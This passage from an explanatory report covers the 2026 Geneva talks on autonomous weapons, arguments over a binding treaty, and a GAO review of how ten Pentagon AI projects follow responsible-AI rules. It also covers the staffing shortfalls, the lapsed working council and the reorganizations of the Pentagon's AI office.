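The conference adopted neither plan. Russian objections blocked an agreement to start treaty negotiations after an all-night session that ended on Saturday, November 21. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian, says countries are instead "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

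Some news stories called this a collapse and others called it an agreement to start developing rules. Both descriptions are defensible, because governments that had previously only discussed the subject have now agreed to write a text, but they have not agreed to make it binding. Russia can also block the result in 2028, as it blocked the treaty mandate in 2026.

The United States also resisted a treaty. Before the conference, Bot Mutiny reported that Russia and the US were trying to block binding rules there.

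By contrast, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said in its August *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the experts' draft was a "strong and sufficient basis" for treaty negotiations in 2027. The draft already covered human judgment and control, realistic testing, and a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. The ICRC also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule that autonomous weapons may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

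Three days after the Geneva conference, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric spoke at the UN Security Council. The title of her published speech calls for keeping the conduct of hostilities within the limits of human control (ICRC, 2026).

Of the earlier examples, the ICRC's proposals would not affect a sensor that only warns a crew or a boat that leaves the choice of target to an operator. A gun that shoots down military drones by itself could remain legal, but the ICRC also wants to confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians, so the gun's automatic mode would be banned in many towns. A sea drone could attack warships by itself under further limits, but a person would have to select the target if it were a fishing boat that an enemy had converted to lay mines.

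### Should the rules be binding?

The best argument for a treaty is that states read the existing law differently. Two armies could review the same weapon under the same duty of distinction and reach opposite conclusions in good faith. Specific prohibitions would settle some of these cases in advance. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) argues that clear rules would also help manufacturers by reducing legal risks and avoiding costly redesigns.

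Timing strengthens this argument. The ICRC says bans have worked best when states agreed on them before armies used the weapon, and cites the bans on certain exploding bullets in 1868 and on blinding lasers in 1995. Most autonomous weapons today defend against missiles or attack objects such as radars and warships, usually away from civilians. A treaty that limited them to such uses would require armies to give up less now than after they had built their plans around attacking people or trucks.

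American officials have argued in earlier rounds that existing law is enough, and that automation can spare civilians by making attacks more precise. The law already forbids all indiscriminate weapons. A nonbinding text could explain how it applies, and governments could revise that text more easily than a binding one as the technology changes. Automation may also make some weapons more precise, but checking this requires test results that armed forces rarely publish. The drop in accuracy on unfamiliar ground is a reason to ask for those results before relying on the claim.

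The main argument against a treaty is that careful states would comply and others might not. Compliance would be unusually hard to check because the same boat can wait for an operator or attack by itself, depending on its software, and an inspector could not tell which software it would run the next day. A country that gave up the autonomous mode could then face an enemy that kept it, and lose every boat whose link to its operator the enemy jammed.

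Supporters can reply that a treaty may do good even without perfect compliance. The ban on anti-personnel mines came in 1997, after most states decided that the milder limits in the Geneva convention were not enough. The number of mine victims has since fallen greatly, though the US and Russia never joined. Countries that want a ban on some autonomous weapons could likewise write their own treaty outside the consensus forum.

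The comparison with mines is only partly reassuring. Mines kill and injure people for years after a war, so the whole world could see the problem and shame those who used them. After a strike by an autonomous boat, investigators may need the attacker's own computer records to establish whether a person chose the target. The ICRC acknowledges that anti-personnel mines have not disappeared, partly because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their rivals do. A treaty could require states to keep such records and to test weapons in agreed ways, which would make cheating somewhat riskier but would not prevent it. If the US did not join, its weapons would still be subject to Directive 3000.09 and the existing law of war.

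## Did the ten projects follow the Pentagon's own rules?

The ten projects followed the Pentagon's rules only in part, judging by what their offices told GAO. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, so the rules that apply to all ten projects are the more general tenets for responsible AI. All ten offices had taken some step to put the governance tenet into practice. Fewer had written the tenets into their software requirements or listed what could go wrong with the software. The central office that was supposed to help them had seven vacancies, and its coordinating council had not met for months.

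### The answers from the ten offices

EconoTimes reports the totals without matching them to projects, so a reader can't tell which answers are about the Navy's target recognition and which are about the Marines' agents.

| Subject | What the ten offices reported |
|---|---|
| Governance | All ten had taken at least one step |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set one up in their guidance or begun to |
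| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| Requirements | Four had none that matched the tenets |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some, and four had not |
| Monitoring after fielding | Seven expected it to be continuous, and three did not know |

The perfect score on governance is the least informative result, because a single step was enough to earn it, and a board set up in a guidance document may never review the software. Nine offices had an oversight body or were creating one, but only seven had begun to set out oversight activities, so at least two had not begun to define what theirs would do.

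Four offices reported no requirements that matched the Pentagon's tenets. Their software is not necessarily unsafe, and they may well have had other safety requirements. An office could require a drone detector to find 95 percent of drones and raise few false alarms without connecting this to the tenets. An experiment with AI agents may not have formal requirements yet, because its purpose is to find out what the agents can do. Having a requirement also does not guarantee good software, as SOCOM's 85 percent precision target shows.

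The missing requirements are still a problem, because companies generally deliver what their contracts specify. Adding a requirement later gets more expensive the longer an office waits. If an office decides after signing that a boat's software must record every alert, it will probably have to pay for the change and retest the software.

The six offices that had identified operational risks had looked for problems and found some, so their projects are not necessarily the most dangerous. Recognition software and language models both have known weaknesses, so an office that has identified no risks has probably only just started or has not looked very hard. But identifying a risk does not reduce it. An office that knows its detector mistakes crows for drones still has to decide how many such mistakes a crew can tolerate, and what to do if there are more.

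Three offices did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the software's outputs after it entered service. This is a milder answer than "no", and some of the projects were years from the field, but monitoring takes preparation. Suppose operators check 100 of a detector's alerts each month and normally find 32 of them correct, as in the earlier example of a good detector looking for rare targets. Chance alone would seldom move that number below about 23 or above about 41. If only 15 were correct one month, something had probably changed, perhaps the terrain or the enemy's camouflage. Operators can notice this only if the system saves its images and labels and someone checks them. A boat with a weak radio link also has to carry the records back. If an office leaves the question open until the software is in use, it may find that the system was built without a way to record this data.

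All these answers come from people describing their own projects. An office has little to gain by admitting that it has identified no risks, so the unfavorable answers are probably more reliable than the favorable ones. Some of those who answered "don't know" may have been the wrong people to ask.

The totals also don't show how the gaps overlap. There were 11 gaps among the ten projects: four offices without matching requirements, four without identified risks and three unsure about monitoring. At least one project therefore had more than one gap. All ten projects could have had at least one, or as many as six could have had none if the gaps were concentrated in the same few projects.

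### Tools out of reach and models nobody could inspect

Some components described obstacles to GAO. A Marine Corps response said that tools for responsible AI were not available in the classified environment, Bot Mutiny reports. Classified networks are separate from the internet and from the Pentagon's ordinary networks, so a checklist or testing program that works on one network may not be installed on another. This is a problem because much military AI has to run on classified networks, where outsiders are least able to spot mistakes.

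The Air Force said in its response that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. One of the Pentagon's five ethical principles calls for staff to be able to audit these things. A buyer can still test such a model by giving it thousands of images and counting the errors. But if the buyer doesn't know which images the company used for training, the test may include some of them, which could make the score too high.

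The January 2026 strategy could make this harder. Its 30-day goal for new commercial models leaves little time for outside testing, and its "any lawful use" requirement does not oblige a company to disclose how it built the model. The Pentagon could ask for this disclosure in the same contracts, and would probably have the most leverage before signing them.

### Three people for 378 use cases

The Responsible AI Division is in charge of much of the work on responsible AI at the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office. A 2023 memo authorized ten positions for the division, including an AI ethicist, and three of the ten were filled in February 2026.

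If those three had shared the Pentagon's 378 reported use cases equally and done nothing else, each would have had 126, with less than two working days a year per use case. The division is not supposed to review every project, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much direct help a project office could expect. Other CDAO staff also work on the subject. Officials told GAO that the CDAO's Policy Branch compares AI use cases with existing policy to find gaps and safety problems, and that another branch plans to collect lessons from across the department.

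CDAO officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the vacancies or grow while the office was being reorganized. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) notes that GAO does not identify the seven empty posts, which makes it hard to judge what expertise was missing. Losing a systems engineer who knows how to test software would hurt the ten projects differently than losing a program manager.

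The vacancies are part of a wider loss of staff. DefenseScoop reported that many senior leaders and technical employees left the CDAO after President Trump told federal agencies to cut their workforces at the start of his second term. According to budget documents for fiscal year 2026, the office's chief technology officer post "no longer exists or manages resources".

### A plan about 18 months behind schedule

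CDAO records from April 2026 listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 plan as unfinished, so 35 were complete. According to Bureaucracy Times, an unsigned secondary source, the Pentagon had set yearly percentage targets for completing the plan, which the table converts into lines of effort.

| Date | Share complete | Lines of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Target for the end of September 2024 | 56% | about 36 |
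| Target for the end of September 2025 | 76% | about 49 |
| Target for the end of September 2026 | 84% | about 54 |
| Actual figure in April 2026 | 55% | 35 |

By April 2026 the Pentagon had not quite reached the level it had planned for September 2024. It had completed about nine lines of effort a year since publishing the plan. At that pace, the remaining 29 would take until the middle of 2029, and they may well be harder than those already completed.

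The count gives every line of effort equal weight, although naming a person in charge of responsible AI takes far less work than building a reliable way to test target recognition. A more basic weakness that GAO found, according to Bureaucracy Times, is that the CDAO tracked whether people had finished their assignments but had no measure of how far projects were putting responsible AI into practice. The Pentagon could therefore finish all 64 lines of effort and still not know whether its target-recognition software had become more dependable.

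### The council that stopped meeting

The Responsible AI Working Council, set up in May 2021, is the one forum meant for staff from different components to discuss responsible AI. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on managing AI risks, though both are arguably part of the same job.

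According to Bot Mutiny, officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Joint Staff, which supports the military's top officers, had trouble coordinating work under the 2022 plan. The Air Force was building its own oversight system and found it hard to obtain practices that other components already used. Without a meeting, each component may duplicate work that one of them could have shared.

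The ten project offices answered GAO's questions in the summer of 2025, almost entirely within this gap. An active council might have helped some of them turn the tenets into requirements or list their risks. But the gap is a weak excuse, because it lasted less than a year and the tenets had applied since 2021.

When GAO finished its audit, the council was meeting again but still had no charter, which would set out its responsibilities and how often it meets. GAO warned that the council could stop meeting again. A charter would give the components a fixed date to cite when a meeting doesn't happen, though it couldn't force busy officials to attend.

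### From the deputy secretary's office to the research chief

The office in charge of this work has moved within the Pentagon's hierarchy several times. The Pentagon created its forerunner, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, in 2018 under the department's chief information officer. In December 2021 the deputy secretary of defense ordered the creation of the CDAO, which would report directly to the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes this as an elevation intended to give the new officer more power.

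On August 14, 2025, the day GAO's survey closed, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of the CDAO. In the official notice, CDAO (2025) said the change would "accelerate Department-wide AI transformation". Feinberg also promised in his memo closer links between research and use in the field, and clearer long-term responsibility for the department's main AI platforms.

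The Congressional Research Service calls the move "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said it signaled to the force that AI "isn't a priority". Andrew Mapes, then the CDAO's acting deputy, disagreed, saying in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that bringing the Pentagon's innovation offices together under its chief technology officer had let the CDAO move much faster. Both had a stake in the question, since Shanahan had built the earlier center and Mapes was helping to run the new arrangement.

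The record on responsible AI does not clearly support either of them. The council lapsed while the CDAO still reported directly to the deputy secretary, so the office's high position did not prevent the lapse, and the council resumed in the month of the move. But CDAO officials cited the restructuring that followed the move as a reason the empty posts would probably stay empty. The Pentagon could easily be delivering AI faster and also be slower to hire the people who check it.

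Another reorganization followed in January 2026, alongside the new AI strategy. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that its logic was appealing, but that it blurred the lines between the CDAO and neighboring technology offices, and he predicted friction. Mike Groen, who succeeded Shanahan at the old center, agreed and looked forward to the Pentagon writing code instead of reorganizing.

### The Super Intelligence Office

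On November 13, 2026, the Pentagon announced that the CDAO was now the Department of War Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The official release, reprinted by Soldier Systems, confirms the new name and says that existing programs, requests to industry and partnerships will continue without interruption. It describes the office's job as putting "SI tools in the hands of warfighters at speed and scale". It does not mention responsible AI, though an announcement about a name and a logo would not necessarily do so.

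*Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) traces the new name to an executive order of September 2026 that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents, websites and job titles. The name does not mean that the Pentagon has built a superintelligence, which researchers usually understand as a hypothetical system more capable than people. The order does not change existing regulations on AI, so the tenets and the directive on weapons should still apply, and the office presumably inherits GAO's recommendations.

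The redesigned website has also made it harder for Congress and the public to find out who is responsible for a system as widely used as Maven. In late November it listed only two leaders, Cameron Stanley and Mapes, while earlier versions had named more. An anonymous source told Vincent that several senior posts were vacant and that the Army colonel appointed to run the Maven Smart System over the summer no longer held the job. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who held it. A project office that needs advice can presumably still find the right person through internal channels.

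### Do safeguards slow adoption or help it?

The Pentagon's case for speed is that American troops may die if an adversary fields better AI first. CDAO's web page *Organization* accordingly promises "shattering bureaucratic inertia" by adopting advanced AI from private companies. The argument is strongest for defensive systems like the XM30's drone sensors, because time spent on paperwork leaves crews without them for longer.

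GAO accepts much of this. Its report opens by noting that US adversaries are investing heavily in AI, and it treats faster adoption as a legitimate goal. But GAO argues, as the Pentagon did in its 2022 plan, that soldiers will adopt AI quickly and confidently only if the Pentagon develops it responsibly.

The evidence for that claim is mixed. The West Point cadets were more willing to follow an adviser described as well tested, which fits GAO's argument. But the advice was right or wrong at random, so the description also made them more willing to follow bad advice. Testing helps only if the results are good and soldiers also hear about the failures.

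Maven is an awkward case for GAO because its users roughly doubled between January and September 2026, while most posts in the division for responsible AI were empty and unlikely to be filled soon. Distrust evidently did not stop people from signing up, but the number of accounts is a poor measure of trust, since a staff officer may have little choice about which system to use in a war.

Whether a check is worth the delay depends mainly on how long it takes and how likely it is to find a serious fault. Suppose that a detector will be useful for 24 months before the enemy's equipment changes, and that there is a 20 percent chance of a fault that would take it out of service for 12 of them. A check that reliably finds the fault beforehand, and lets engineers repair it without further delay, saves on average

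0.2 × 12 months = 2.4 months of use

In that case, a two-month check is slightly worthwhile, but a six-month check is not. These numbers are invented and count only time in service. If the fault could also lead soldiers to fire on civilians or their own side, a much longer check would be justified. Based on this calculation, understaffing may also make the case for speed look better than it is. Three people take longer to answer a question than ten, so project offices come to see safeguards as slow, even though some of the delay comes from vacancies.

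The January strategy requires the CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with the strategy's directives, EconoTimes reports. If the CDAO measured errors and how well projects follow the tenets, as well as the benefits to missions, the Pentagon could compare projects and find out whether the careful ones take longer to reach troops.

### What GAO recommended and what Congress could do

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the working council a charter defining its roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule, and that it address the Responsible AI Division's staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations. EconoTimes reported in late October that they were still open, which is normal ten days after publication, and that GAO had set no completion date.

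Officials should be able to write the charter in a few weeks at almost no cost. Staffing is much harder, because the office has to hire people with scarce skills on government salaries during a reorganization. The recommendation is also loosely worded, so the Pentagon might satisfy it by filling the seven posts, borrowing specialists from the components, or possibly showing that it needs fewer people than it thought in 2023.

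Earlier recommendations give some reason to doubt that agreement will lead to quick action. In December 2023, GAO found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions needed AI skills. It made three recommendations:

- assign responsibility for finishing the work of defining and identifying that workforce;
- set a timeline for doing so;
- make the department's personnel plan consistent with its other strategies.

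The Pentagon partly agreed, and in August 2024 it sent GAO a plan to label the relevant jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026 and finish assigning responsibility by the end of March 2027. It said the labeling needed more money. By September 2025 it had sent nothing further, and GAO considered only the personnel plan partly fixed. Until the Pentagon can count its AI specialists, it will find it hard to judge whether three people are enough for responsible AI, or whether someone suitable already works in another office.

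GAO had also made an earlier recommendation on collaboration, probably in a 2022 review. In that review, GAO found that the Pentagon's AI strategies did not fully describe the resources they needed or the risks of adopting AI, and that the Pentagon's inventory of AI projects left out classified activities. If the inventory still leaves them out, the CDAO may not know about some of the projects whose staff can't access the tools for responsible AI.

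According to Bot Mutiny, the earlier recommendations on collaboration and the workforce were still open in May 2026. GAO therefore suggested that Congress consider directing the Pentagon to carry them out. Congress can include such an order, with a deadline, in the annual defense authorization law.

Congress has already changed the reporting line of another technology office, the Defense Innovation Unit. The unit once reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, as the CDAO does now. Senior officials reportedly said that this "impeded its influence", and the defense law for fiscal year 2024 required the unit's director to report directly to the secretary of defense. In December 2025, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might consider the same for the CDAO, or ask GAO to study how different reporting lines affect the Pentagon's ability to field AI safely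 and quickly. A new reporting line would give the office's head more authority. But the council lapsed under the deputy secretary, so Congress would probably achieve more for the ten projects by requiring regular meetings and paying for the seven missing staff.
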